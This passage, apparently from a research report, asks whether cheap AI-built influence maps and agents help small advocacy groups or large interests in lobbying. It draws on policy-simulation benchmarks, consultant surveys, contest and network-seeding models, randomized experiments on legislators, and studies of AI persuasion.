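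The commercial platforms are adding agents too. Spaak calls its product an "agentic operating system" that monitors thousands of sources and writes impact assessments and briefings. Quorum's *The Top Alternative to FiscalNote for Public Affairs Teams* advertises an agent that turns a client's announcements into outreach to legislators. These are sales descriptions, and the Public Affairs Council says it prints such blurbs without evaluating them. *FiscalNote vs Quorum* (van Erven, 2026), a comparison on FiscalNote's own site, describes both companies as tracking legislation at every level of government and building AI on top of that tracking. If that is right, their agents still depend on the underlying databases.

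### Tests against the record

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test so far of predictions that a lobbyist would want from a map of a policy process. It draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. Models predicted whether a bill would pass, whom a policy would affect, and whether each affected party would gain or lose. They were supposed to use only evidence dated before the decision.

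The researchers could check the answers about passage against official records. They used 99 bills, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed, and scored balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups. A model given only the text of the bill scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored higher, at 0.86, because few federal bills on AI become law. Adding a dated list of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89, but with so few bills, its lead over the simple rule amounts to a handful of cases. Another set-up reached 0.96, but its models had finished training after 64% of the bills, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes.

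The answers about who gains and loses were scored against a weaker standard. On twelve broad categories, such as "model developers", a small model with special training reached an F1 of 0.62 for identifying who was affected and 0.85 for telling benefit from harm. It beat much larger models without that training by at least 0.17 on both. But the reference answers mixed researched cases with automatically generated labels. An influence map needs named organisations, and a separate test used 260 researched cases about them. On that test, the trained model averaged 0.69 on benefit and harm, against 0.61 without the training. People find the task fairly easy in clear cases. Where two human coders both chose benefit or harm, they agreed 95% of the time.

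More elaborate systems often did worse. When Le and colleagues gave each participant its own agent, scores for benefit and harm were 0.07 to 0.12 lower than with one prompt that covered everyone. Claude had extracted the reference answers for this test from expert analyses, so the scores partly measure agreement between two models. Longer profiles of the participants' activities and interests cut one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45, and it rose to 0.72 only after the researchers added sixteen worked examples from earlier policies. A charity that gives the model a long profile of every official may therefore get a worse answer than one that gives it a few good precedents.

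Most of the models in these tests were far weaker than the best ones on sale in late 2026. GPT-3.5, for instance, has no training data from after 2021. The scores therefore probably understate what a current system could do with the same documents. But better models won't recover private negotiations that nobody recorded, and Le and colleagues list that gap among the limits of their data.

### Simulated politics

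Some researchers go further and have AI agents act out the policy process. A lobbyist might hope to rehearse a campaign by trying an argument on a simulated committee before taking it to the real one. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections, parliaments, lobbying and budget negotiations, but only the elections can be compared with real results.

One study simulated elections to the lower house in seven countries. The best of its four models correctly named the largest party in two of them, Germany and Japan. In four countries, the model's ranking of the parties had a correlation above 0.6 with the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. It got the United States wrong, even though a random guess between the two parties would be right half the time. The study gave the simulated voters the previous election's vote shares and scaled their party habits to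 match, so some of the agreement may only reflect that elections tend to resemble the ones before.

The parliamentary part used 100 fictional bills. Each interest group could brief up to twelve legislators, truthfully or not, and then offer campaign contributions. In one model, about 90% of legislators voted for a bill after hearing from a group that stood to gain from it, and about 30% did after hearing from one that stood to lose. Real legislators are surely harder to sway. The direction of the overall effect differed among the four models. Lobbying raised the share of bills enacted by 11 percentage points in one model and lowered it by 5 in another. Removing lobbying changed whether a bill was enacted in 17% of cases on average, compared with 29% for removing party discipline. These figures describe how the models behave when they play politicians, and there are no real votes to compare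 them with.

Le and colleagues found a reason to distrust rehearsals of this kind. They replayed 121 cases in which one simulated participant had accepted another's proposal. The recipient took the suggested action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% of the time after reading it in full, and 40.5% of the time when the researchers merely listed the action as an option, with no argument. The argument apparently added nothing, so someone who practised on these agents could easily mistake the effect of mentioning an idea for the effect of arguing well.

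Simulated alliances have similar problems. Agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other for a US programme that gives researchers computing power. In reality, six companies had made parallel commitments to the government, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. In a scenario about semiconductor export controls, none of 77 simulated coalitions included both American and Chinese participants. When the instructions called for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A lobbyist who relied on a map with such ties would look for relationships that don't exist.

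### Who uses these tools, and at what cost

Political professionals have taken up AI quickly despite these weaknesses. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) that 57% used AI daily for work, up from 34% a year before. The figure was 64% among Republican consultants and 49% among Democratic ones. Summarising or analysing large amounts of text is the use closest to mapping, and the share who named it as one of AI's most valuable uses rose from 24% to 37%. Only 13% actively used agents, though another quarter had experimented with them.

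The survey also breaks some answers down by the size of the consultant's firm.

| Employees | Pays for enterprise or custom tools | Pays for individual subscriptions | Free versions only | Has used agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 14% | 76% | 18% | 33% |
| 6–25 | 33% | 60% | 4% | 37% |
| 26 or more | 61% | 42% | 2% | 49% |

Most small firms already have chatbots, but they are much less likely than large firms to have tools fitted to their own data and work. The gap in enterprise tools is far too large to be chance. The gap in agent use is less certain because it is based on fewer than 60 people at large firms and about 80 at the smallest. Accuracy was the most common complaint, raised by about two thirds of consultants, while only 13% named cost.

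Consultants mostly serve campaigns, and a big consultancy is not the same as a rich interest group. The nearest figure for lobbying comes from a survey of Washington policy insiders by Avoq (2026), a public affairs firm, which found that 96% used AI tools "personally or professionally". That figure would include people who use AI only outside work. Neither survey compares rich and poor advocacy groups, which would be the best way to tell whether AI has a levelling or amplifying effect.

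Money mainly buys data that someone else has gathered and keeps up to date. FiscalNote's *Government Relations Technology* advertises contact details for more than 60,000 officeholders and staff in the US and more than 6,000 in the EU. Finished maps are also for sale. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026), an article for subscribers, presents an interactive map of the companies, lobbyists and money involved in AI policy.

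A general-purpose model can do much of the rest for little money, because bills, votes and hearings are free to read. ENGIE ran its system on GPT-4o mini, a small model it chose partly for its low cost. Loffredo and Yun published sample code for an agent like theirs, although they warned in early 2025 that building one was technically demanding. Jeffries's office told reporters that it had spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools between January 2025 and November 2026, or less than $250 a month for all its official uses. The staffer's program was a private project outside that budget, and the social media company X charged for the posts the program read.

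The greater burden is likely to be people's time. One ENGIE user in the developers' own pilot said the system "saves us days of reading", but nobody has measured the time saved. Even if that is true, someone who knows the subject has to check the output for errors such as the wrong mayor, a missing clause or an invented alliance. A large trade association can give that job to its policy staff, while at a small charity it falls to the same person who writes the letters and phones the offices.

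## In theory, who gains when targeting becomes cheaper?

Economists often describe competition for influence as a Tullock contest, a game Gordon Tullock set out in 1980. Each side spends effort to win a prize and can't get that effort back. The side that spends more effort is more likely to win, but not certain to. The game leaves out most of politics, but it helps explain how the same cheap influence map could have a levelling effect in one situation and an amplifying effect in another.

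### A firm against a citizen group

Suppose a firm wants a clause in a bill and a citizen group wants it out. Winning is worth V to the firm and W to the group. The firm makes effort x and the group makes effort y, both measured by what they cost. The firm's chance of winning is

p = axʳ / (axʳ + byʳ)

and the group's chance is 1 − p. Here a and b are the effectiveness of each side's effort, and r is the sensitivity of the outcome to effort. If all three equal 1, each side's chance is simply its share of the total effort. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2022), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, a survey of the theory, note that p can also stand for a share of a divisible prize, which suits a clause that the two sides might split by amendment.

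The firm's expected net gain is pV − x, and the group's is (1 − p)W − y. Each side raises its effort until one more unit brings in exactly one unit of expected benefit. A small increase in x raises p at the rate rp(1 − p)/x, so the two sides settle at

x = rp(1 − p)V and y = rp(1 − p)W.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own effort. Each side spends in proportion to its stake, and the firm's odds of winning are

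p/(1 − p) = (a/b)(V/W)ʳ.

Suppose the firm's stake is 10 and the group's is 2, in units of $100,000. If a, b and r are all 1, the firm spends 1.39 and wins with probability 5/6, so its expected net gain is 6.94. The group spends 0.28 for a 1/6 chance of winning 2, so its expected net gain is 0.056, or about $5,600. The group's stake is what its supporters will back with money and time, which need not equal what the clause is worth to the public. It may be small if each supporter has only a little to gain.

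### The price of entry

If an influence map costs 0.1, or $10,000, the group would lose money by competing, because its net gain before paying for the map is only 0.056. It therefore stays out, and the firm wins with a token effort. If AI cuts the cost to 0.01, the group enters. Its chance of winning rises from 0 to 1/6, and it nets 0.046 after paying for the map. The firm's net gain falls from almost 10 to 6.94. Because the firm loses so much more than the group gains, it has a reason to offer the group a concession before the contest begins.

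Against this firm, a group needs a stake of at least 2.5 to justify a fixed cost of 0.1, and about 1.07 to justify one of 0.01. The cheaper map therefore brings in only groups with stakes between those figures, since those with more would have competed anyway and those with less still stay out. Other fixed costs can also keep a group out. If the group in the example must spend 0.05 on travel and paperwork as well as 0.01 on the map, its stake is still slightly too small to justify entering.

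The economists Hillman and Riley showed in 1989 that when stakes are unequal, the players with less to gain sometimes stay out of a contest. This may explain why so few players lobby actively, as *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* recounts (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013).

Cheap entry can also attract richer competitors. Suppose the prize is a subsidy that only one applicant can get, and a second firm with a stake of 10 enters. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, derive the equilibrium for any number of players. By their formula, the two firms spend 2.5 each and the group spends nothing, even if its map is free. The group would need a stake above 5 to take part. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, show more generally that with many potential entrants of each type and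 a small enough entry fee, only one type enters, typically the most efficient. On a yes-or-no question, the second firm would be on the same side as either the group or the first firm, so the result applies mainly to contests over money.

The formula probably exaggerates the gain from entry, because it assumes that a side that makes no effort always loses to a side that makes any effort at all. In practice, officials have their own opinions and voters, so a group that makes no effort sometimes gets what it wants.

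### Better tools for one side or both

Now suppose both sides are already competing, and only the firm gets a tool that doubles the effect of its effort. The firm's odds of winning rise from 5:1 to 10:1, and the group's chance falls from 1/6 to 1/11. The firm's spending also falls, from 1.39 to 0.83. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the discouragement effect. A weaker player has less reason to try against a stronger one, so the stronger one can put in less effort too. The group's net gain shrinks to 0.017, so even a map that costs 0.02 would now keep it out.

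If only the group gets the tool, its chance of winning rises to 2/7, and the firm responds by spending 2.04. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, similarly found that a higher stake for the underdog makes both sides try harder, while a higher stake for the favourite makes the underdog try less. The group would need a tool that made its effort five times as effective as the firm's to have an equal chance of winning.

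If both sides' effort becomes twice as effective, a and b cancel out and nothing changes, including what each side spends. The companies that make the tools may still gain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if all users have equal access. Access may also be unequal, since large political consultancies are much more likely than small ones to pay for enterprise or custom AI tools.

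### When effort counts for more

Giving both sides the same map may still change their chances of winning, because a map can change how much effort counts. Without one, both sides waste visits on the wrong offices, and the outcome depends a good deal on luck. With one, effort may produce results more reliably, which corresponds to a higher r. The firm spends five times as much as the group whatever r is. At r = 0.5, its odds of winning are about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 0.69. At r = 1, they are 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83.

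| Case | Firm spends | Group spends | Group's chance | Group's net gain, before paying for a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (a = b = r = 1) | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1/6 | 0.056 |
| Only the firm's effort doubles in effectiveness | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1/11 | 0.017 |
| Only the group's effort does | 2.04 | 0.41 | 2/7 | 0.163 |
| Both sides' effort does | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1/6 | 0.056 |
| Less sensitive outcome (r = 0.5) | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.405 |

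At r = 0.5, the group's net gain would easily cover a map that costs 0.1. At r = 1 it wouldn't, and when r reaches about 1.16 the group has no net gain even before paying for the map. If better maps raise r, they could therefore drive out some of the groups that entered when maps became cheaper. But it isn't clear that maps do raise r. If both sides use them to find the same few offices, whose staff have limited time, extra effort might count for less than before.

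In *Competitive Contagion in Networks*, Goyal and Kearns (2011) study a related problem in which two firms, Red and Blue, both know a social network perfectly. Each has a budget for winning over a few people at the start, and those people then influence their neighbours. Suppose each additional converted neighbour adds no more to a person's chance of converting than the one before, and people who convert choose Red with a probability equal to Red's share of their converted neighbours. Then, if neither firm randomises, the ratio of the richer firm's final followers to the poorer firm's is at most twice the ratio of their budgets, whatever the network.

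If people favour the locally more popular side even slightly more than in proportion to its share of support, there is no upper limit across all networks on how much a lead can grow, because the bias compounds as influence passes from one layer of people to the next. For example, if each layer raises the odds in Red's favour to the power of 1.1, a lead of 5 to 1 becomes about 13 to 1 after five layers. Goyal and Kearns had consumers in mind, and a legislature has few layers, but a campaign that works through voters and local newspapers might have several. In such a campaign, perfect information for both sides wouldn't protect the poorer one.

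### Complements and substitutes

A map may mainly make the firm's effort more effective, or the group's, depending on what each already has. Two resources are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with a map and the staff to act on it. They are substitutes if one can take the place of the other, as when a map replaces a paid adviser.

In this contest, giving both sides the same map at the same price can either hurt or help the group. Suppose first that the map doubles the effectiveness of anyone who has policy staff and does nothing for anyone else. If only the firm has staff, the group's chance of winning falls from 1/6 to 1/11. Now suppose instead that the map does the same job as an adviser who doubles effectiveness, and that the firm already employs one but the group cannot afford to. The group's chance then starts at 1/11 and rises to 1/6 when both sides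 get the map, because only the group learns anything new from it.

There are reasons to expect some of each. Flöthe writes in *The costs of interest representation* that, according to existing scholarship, money helps a group supply officials with information. If so, a map that shows two groups which official needs a cost estimate is worth more to the group that can pay for the estimate.

A map also can't do all of an adviser's job. *Who Lobbies Whom?* (2018) presents a model in which interest groups lobby policymakers directly if their issues are often politically prominent, and must hire intermediaries if they rarely are. Frequent prominence makes a lasting relationship possible, which gives the group a reason to tell the truth. On this account, a group whose issue is rarely prominent hires a lobbyist partly because officials have dealt with that lobbyist before. A map would save the group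 the fee for finding out whom to see, but the group would still have to pay for a lobbyist whom officials believe.

A map therefore most likely substitutes for research and makes everything that comes after research more valuable. Its net effect depends on whether research or the later work was holding the poorer side back.

### A few more random contacts

Perhaps nobody gains much from knowing who is connected to whom. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) study how much it helps to know a network when trying to spread information through it. In their model, a campaigner tells a few people, the seeds, and everyone who hears the news gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour, succeeding with probability c. They compare the best possible choice of seeds with a slightly larger number of seeds picked at random.

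Their simplest example is a star, in which a large number n of people each know only the person at the centre, and c is one half. Telling the centre reaches about n/2 people. Telling one person at random reaches only about n/4, because half the time the news never gets to the centre. But a highly connected person is easy to reach by accident, because so many people know them. If the campaign tells five random people, the centre misses the news only one time in 32, so the campaign reaches about 97% as many people as it would by telling the centre directly.

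Akbarpour and colleagues study random networks in which people have d contacts on average and pass news to each with probability c. They prove that in very large populations, if cd is greater than 1, so that each person passes the news to more than one other on average, random seeding needs only a few extra seeds to match even a campaigner who knows in advance who will talk to whom. If cd is 1 or less, the news reaches only a negligible share of the population, however well the campaigner chooses. In simulated networks of 1,000 people with cd = 1.5, seven random seeds did at least 95% as well as five perfectly chosen ones. On part of Facebook's network, with about 4,000 people and c = 5%, ten random seeds beat eleven picked by a standard measure of centrality. In the final version, published in 2025, they report that the findings hold across a broad range of random networks.

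This result depends on one conversation being enough to make someone act. If people act only after hearing from several others, scattered seeds rarely reinforce each other. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested this in 200 villages in Malawi. They found that choosing well-connected farmers to learn a new farming technique first made a difference, apparently because many farmers needed to learn from more than one person. Akbarpour and colleagues, working from an earlier draft, reply that the technique hardly spread beyond the seeds under any strategy, and that they too expect targeting to help in that situation. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) reports that, in simulations where people act only after several others do, a method using the network's structure achieved about 80%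 of the best possible spread, compared with about 50% for random seeding.

The time available also matters. In simulations on Indian village networks, random seeding needed the most extra seeds when only the first one or two rounds of conversation counted, though still fewer than 15. Shortly before a vote, a campaigner may have time for only that many rounds.

Akbarpour and colleagues were also comparing the cost of extra seeds with the cost of data. They cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages takes about $190,000 and eight months. AI changes that comparison when the ties are in public records, because a map that costs almost nothing is worth having even if it saves only two seeds. A rough map may be enough. *Seeding a Simple Contagion* (Sadler, 2025) proposes sorting people into broad categories, estimating how many others a seed in each category would reach,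 and seeding the best category. This method needs far less detailed data than the usual ones, so an organisation with a costly database might have little advantage over one with a crude list.

Only part of this carries over to legislatures. It applies to campaigns to make a fact widely known among voters, reporters or congressional staff, where a small group without a map was probably not losing much. Changing a particular decision is different, because legislators are not interchangeable. A charity that wrote to seven senators at random in June 2025 would have had a 7% chance of including Marsha Blackburn. Colleagues might have told her about the letter, but she already knew about the clause and needed a reason to oppose it. A senator thinking of breaking with the party may also want to hear from several people first, as the farmers in Malawi did.

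### Whom to lobby

Groll and Prummer (2016), in *Whom to Lobby?*, model the inside of a legislature more directly. Two opposed interest groups each choose a decision-maker to give resources to, and decision-makers share what they receive with their contacts. The best target depends on the decision-makers' ideologies and their connections to each other. Decision-makers' existing ideological leanings become stronger when more resources flow through the network or when like-minded people are mostly connected to each other.

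Groll and Prummer find that the two groups' efforts do not cancel out, which is a reason not to rely too much on the simple contest, where doubling both sides' effectiveness changes nothing. Each side's advantage in a network depends on the ties it faces. For example, a group whose natural allies share their briefings widely might gain more from one visit than a rival whose allies work alone. Equally good maps of the network would then help whichever side has the better-placed allies, which may or may not be the richer side.

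The friendliest official is not always the best target, though lobbyists often approach allies. *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (2025) presents a theory in which private access to a like-minded policymaker is not necessarily worth more than access to one who disagrees, especially if the policymaker is powerful. A map that ranks officials by sympathy alone could therefore mislead its user.

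Rivals with good maps of who influences whom may also target the same people. In Lever's (2009) *A model of political campaigns, lobbying and marketing over social networks*, two competitors choose whom to persuade, and in equilibrium both direct their resources towards people with more influence over others. If lobbyists would use better maps the same way, knowing whom to target becomes less of an advantage as more lobbyists learn it, and being able to get an appointment with those people becomes more of one.

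### Telling the effects apart

If cheap maps have a levelling effect, it should show first in who takes part. Groups that had never worked on an issue would start doing so, and some would win changes they would not otherwise have won. An increase in comments or emails alone would not be evidence of levelling. If maps replace advisers, the groups with the least staff and the fewest contacts should gain the most, and groups that stop paying for research should do no worse than before.

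If the effect is amplifying, the same tool should help organisations more when they already have staff, money and contacts. Spending should also become a better predictor of who wins, even on issues where both sides have similar tools, which is what a higher r means. Large organisations might instead gain an advantage from private data or custom software, in which case the gap should narrow once smaller groups get the same tools.

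It is also possible that maps make little difference. If so, groups that contact a few more officials or voters, chosen more or less at random, should do about as well as groups that choose carefully.

The number of groups using AI doesn't show which side is gaining, since universal use is compatible with every row of the table above. Total spending on lobbying can also be misleading. In the example, it rises from almost nothing to 1.67 when the group can afford to enter, and falls to 0.99 when the firm alone gets a better tool. It would be more informative to run a trial that gives the same map to a random selection of large and small groups, then compares what happens to their proposals with what happens to those of similar groups that didn't get it.

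## How much does reaching the right official change policy?

An influence map is worth no more than the contact it leads to. Suppose ten members of a 21-seat committee support a charity's amendment, ten oppose it, and a visit can sway only the one who is undecided. If a visit makes that member 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, a charity that knows whom to visit raises its chance of winning by 12 points. A charity that visits one member at random raises its chance by about 0.6 of a point on average. The map therefore adds more than 11 points, but even a perfect map would add nothing if visits didn't sway anybody.

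### Helping allies or answering opponents

Lobbyists seldom focus on undecided legislators. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite decades of research showing that lobbyists spent most of their time with legislators who already agreed with them and avoided their opponents. That is puzzling if lobbying is meant to change minds. Groups also don't seem to be simply buying votes. One careful study estimated that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions, and congressional offices give plenty of access to think tanks and charities that donate nothing.

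Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators are short of time and staff. To have much influence on a policy, legislators must draft amendments, negotiate and recruit colleagues, and they care about more issues than their offices can handle. Lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already want the same thing, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. If a lobbyist does an hour's work for every hour an aide spends on a bill, the office gets twice as much done for its time and has a reason to spend more of it on that bill. A legislator who opposes the bill has no use for the help. Such help takes skilled staff, so the theory implies that a map is more useful to groups that already have such staff.

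David Austen-Smith and John Wright had proposed a different explanation, counteractive lobbying, in 1994. In Hall and Deardorff's summary, groups sometimes lobby their allies to cancel out lobbying by the other side. If a trade association gives a senator friendly to a charity evidence against the charity's position, the charity has to answer it or risk losing the senator's vote. The model implies that both sides concentrate on legislators who are about equally likely to vote either way, and that nobody lobbies those whose votes are almost certain. Hall and Deardorff object that groups would then lobby undecided legislators more than their allies, whereas most studies find the reverse. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

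For Hall and Deardorff, the best target is a committed ally who has a position to act from, such as a committee seat, but too few staff to use it. For Austen-Smith and Wright, it is a wavering legislator whom opponents are lobbying, so the map has to track opponents' visits, which public records rarely show in time. In the 2025 fight over state AI laws, a charity that followed Hall and Deardorff would have offered its help to Maria Cantwell, who went on to propose removing the clause, while one that followed Austen-Smith and Wright would have approached Marsha Blackburn.

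### Experiments on legislators

Lobbyists choose to contact friendly legislators, so comparing those legislators' votes with everyone else's would overstate the effect of lobbying by counting votes the lobbyists would have had anyway. Some researchers have therefore persuaded campaigns to choose at random which legislators to contact.

The political communication researcher Daniel Bergan worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly split 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one of them, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023). The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to MSUToday's *Ask the expert*. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews this research, puts the number of emails at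 only about three per legislator, but each legislator represented only about 3,000 people. The estimated effect is imprecise, with a margin of error on a single vote that could be as much as 18 points either way if the groups were equal in size.

Bergan and Richard Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for an anti-bullying bill. They randomly assigned 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill and connected those who supported it to their legislator. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) estimates that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls didn't increase the effect, and it didn't detectably vary with party, gender or how competitive the district was. Bergan warns that the bill got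 little press coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it, so calls would presumably matter less on a well-known or polarising issue.

In both experiments the messages came from constituents. Professional advocates have had less success. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) cites an experiment in which a phone call from an interest group's staffer made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. It also reports four new experiments run with three lobbyists.

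The first took place in a southern state in 2016. A disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature briefed randomly chosen members, in person, on bills to help veterans. A legislative staffer gave the same information to other members. The advocate met 22 of 24 assigned legislators, so access was not the difficulty, but the assigned legislators were no more likely than the control group to cosponsor the bills. Members assigned to the staffer cosponsored 26.7% of the time, against 16.3% for the control group. But the staffer had by chance drawn two popular bills, and after adjusting for that the effect was 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be luck. Camp and colleagues nonetheless think the staffer was more credible than the advocate, partly because the same staffer had increased cosponsorship by about 5 points in an experiment the year before.

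In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a northern state emailed legislators about budget items and asked them to tweet their support, but hardly any did. In 2016 and 2017, the control group received the same request without the lobbyist's one-page research sheet, so those two experiments tested only the effect of the sheet, which added nothing. In 2018, the control group received nothing from the lobbyist, and nobody in either group tweeted.

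An experiment in California found that lobbying worked better at a restaurant than at the office. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm that asked some legislators to meet at the office, asked others to meet at a restaurant, and left the rest alone. They report in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* that legislators lobbied socially backed the firm's policy on social media over 25 points more often than either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points, perhaps because they also count legislators who were invited but didn't come. Restaurant meetings worked least well with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's.

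| Experiment | Contact | Legislators | Outcome | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Emails from constituents | 120 | Critical votes | +20 |
| Michigan, 2011 | Calls from constituents | 148 | Final vote | +11 to +12 |
| California | Restaurant meeting with a lobbyist | Whole legislature | Social media post | +12, or over +25 |
| Southern state, 2016 | Briefing by an advocate | 81 | Cosponsorship | −1.2 |
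| Southern state, 2016 | Briefing by a staffer | 81 | Cosponsorship | +4.0 |
| Northern state, 2016 | Research sheet from a lobbyist | 210 | Tweet | −1.4 |
| Northern state, 2017 | Research sheet from a lobbyist | 206 | Tweet | −0.9 |
| Northern state, 2018 | Email from a trade association | 196 | Tweet | 0.0 |

Judging by the standard errors in the first three of Camp and colleagues' experiments, the lobbyists probably did not raise support by more than about 3 points. But those experiments left out some of the most important targets. In 2016, the college's lobbyist would not randomize contact with a handful of party leaders, so the researchers excluded them. In 2018, they also excluded the holders of key committee posts. The results therefore apply to ordinary members late in the process, when the text of most bills was nearly final. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter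 more at earlier stages, in setting the agenda, drafting bills and winning over gatekeepers.

Some evidence from Congress suggests that endorsements from well-connected groups help bills gain cosponsors early on, when members have little other information. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) found this pattern in "Dear Colleague" letters, in which members ask one another to support bills. The study was not an experiment, and well-connected groups may prefer to endorse bills that would have done well anyway.

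The New Hampshire result probably doesn't scale up to Congress. *Writing Your Representatives* cites figures of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member in 2013, so three emails would hardly be noticed. Sending more may not help either. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that the volume of messages made no difference to their responses on prominent issues and had a negative effect on obscure ones. The suggested reason is that an extra email is so easy to send that it no longer shows that anyone cares much. Legislators may not know what sways them, but the Michigan experiment also found no benefit from extra calls.

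None of these experiments measures the value of choosing targets well, because the researchers picked their targets at random. Careful targeting would add a lot if a few legislators were far more responsive than the rest and a map could identify them. The Michigan experiment shows no sign of such differences, while the California result suggests that sympathetic legislators are more responsive. Even if all legislators were equally responsive, a map would help find those whose votes could decide the outcome, as in the committee example.

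### Ninety-eight issues

A lobbyist can win over several legislators and still not get the policy they want. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues examined 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Almost every dispute had two sides, and the side with more lobbyists, bigger budgets and more campaign donations won only half the time, according to UNC Endeavors, a university magazine.

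Rich and poor groups may still have had unequal chances. A Cato Institute review notes that businesses often opposed one another and sometimes had citizen groups as allies, so a poor group could win by being on the richer side. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that such alliances might hide the effect of money, and that opposing sides' spending might also hide it by canceling out.

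A more serious objection is that existing policy already reflects past advantages. Suppose industry wants a policy at 100 on some scale, citizen groups want it at 0, and decades of unequal lobbying have moved it to 80. If each side now wins half of all new fights, and each win moves the policy by 5, it will tend to stay near 80. A researcher who counted only the new wins would conclude that money made no difference, although industry had most of what it wanted. Baumgartner and colleagues accept this argument. They found that greater resources don't reliably move a policy from its current position, which is compatible with money having helped move it there in the past.

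Other research suggests that money matters more. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 top interest groups and ten industries on more than 2,000 policy questions and concluded that organised interests do have influence. In an article for Good Authority, members of Baumgartner's team (Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues) argue that businesses can get their way when nobody opposes them or when their opponents can't contest every issue. Cheap maps could help with that by letting a small group follow more issues and find the official responsible for each.

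AI targeting tools would probably help groups block changes more than make them. A new law has to get through every stage, so its opponents need to stop it at only one. The groups that defeated the 2025 clause on state AI laws were defending the status quo, so their victory is weak evidence of whether they could have passed a law of their own. If existing policy favours earlier winners, tools that make it easier for everyone to block change will also protect what those winners gained.

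### Does tailoring the argument help?

An influence map can record what each person believes, and a language model can use that record to write a different argument for each person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

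The study tested three kinds of personalisation. The first gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons. The second trained the model on past conversations, along with the participants' opinions and nine other details, such as age and party. The third used a second model, trained on the same personal data, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point.

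Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, improved from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the best of at least twelve draft replies, matching the older GPT-4o. A small organisation could run such a model, but the researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train the model that chose the replies. Hackenburg and colleagues see dangers both in powerful actors with exclusive training methods and in unscrupulous actors with cheap models.

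Telling a model to rely on facts made it more persuasive but less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a different model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. Such errors could hurt a lobbyist who must deal with the same office again next year.

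Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment in which 1,523 Americans had three-minute conversations with models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On average, a conversation made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to take the side that the model tended to favour. This average depends on the share of conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for a side. Those models had an effect 10.6 points larger than models left to discuss the topic naturally, which had no detectable effect. Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterwards, but Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of their own participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

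### From voters to officials

These findings don't apply directly to officials. The participants were members of the public, who could change an answer without consequences, while a legislator who changes position has to explain it to party leaders, donors and voters. Legislators also have aides to check claims and opponents eager to rebut them. Facts worked best on the public, yet the fact sheets in Camp and colleagues' experiments had no measurable effect on legislators.

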